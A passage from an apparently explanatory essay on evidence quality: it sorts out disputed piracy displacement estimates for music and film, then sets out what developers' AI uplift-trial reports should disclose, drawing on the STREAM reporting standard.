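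These criticisms are fair, but album-level studies can miss a general loss of sales. If file-sharing leads people to buy fewer albums of every kind, sales of heavily and lightly downloaded albums fall together, and comparing them does not reveal the loss.

Their summary also treats different quantities as displacement rates. They give Zentner's 30% as the highest rate, but Zentner estimated a fall in the probability of buying music, not the number of sales lost per copy. They also include Seung-Hyun Hong's 20%, which is the share of the sales decline that file-sharing explains. A 2007 film survey by Rob and Waldfogel did estimate displacement, at about one paid viewing lost for each first unpaid viewing, far above 30%.

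Much of the conflict disappears when the number of sales lost to piracy is separated from piracy's share of the total decline. Suppose album sales fall by 100 million while people download 150 million albums, and the displacement rate is 0.2. Piracy then displaced 30 million sales, and other causes account for the other 70 million. The majority is right that piracy reduced sales, and the doubters are right that it was not the main reason for the decline. The tally supports the first claim fairly well, at least for music and films, but provides little evidence about the second.

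### What an uplift report should disclose

Readers can make these comparisons only if researchers publish enough detail. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for the reports developers publish about their models, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, developers should explain what threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, and which version of the model they tested. They should also report the uncertainty in the scores, how people performed for comparison, and how the results led to their conclusions about risk.

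A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for a model, so a trial with human participants needs more details. The table combines STREAM's approach with lessons from the disputes above.

| What to disclose | What readers can then check |
|---|---|
| Successes and participants in each group, for every outcome | Whether a "fourfold" result is a ratio of odds or of success rates |
| Permitted tools, model versions, safeguards and dates | Whether two studies share a baseline |
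| Recruitment, experience with AI, dropouts and tasks per person | Whether a few people produced most of the data |
| Scoring rules for each step, and who applied them | Whether 56 correct plans should be 33 |
| The limit chosen in advance, the number of comparisons and the full interval | Whether a null result rules out an uplift that matters |
| Changes to the registered plan | Whether the researchers chose an outcome after seeing the data |
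| Funders, their role, and who could prevent publication | Whether anyone with a stake controlled the result |
| Anonymised data and code | Whether the calculations are right |

Some of this could help a wrongdoer, particularly the tasks and the transcripts of conversations with a model. Developers can keep that material private and still publish the number of successes in each group, the interval and a general description of the task. They can show the private material to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, and let the reviewer publish a judgement without the developer's approval.

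A developer that cannot publish a trial can still register its date, size and general subject, so that readers know how many results are missing. Without Paskov and colleagues' interviews, readers of the nine public studies would not have known about the three that may never appear.
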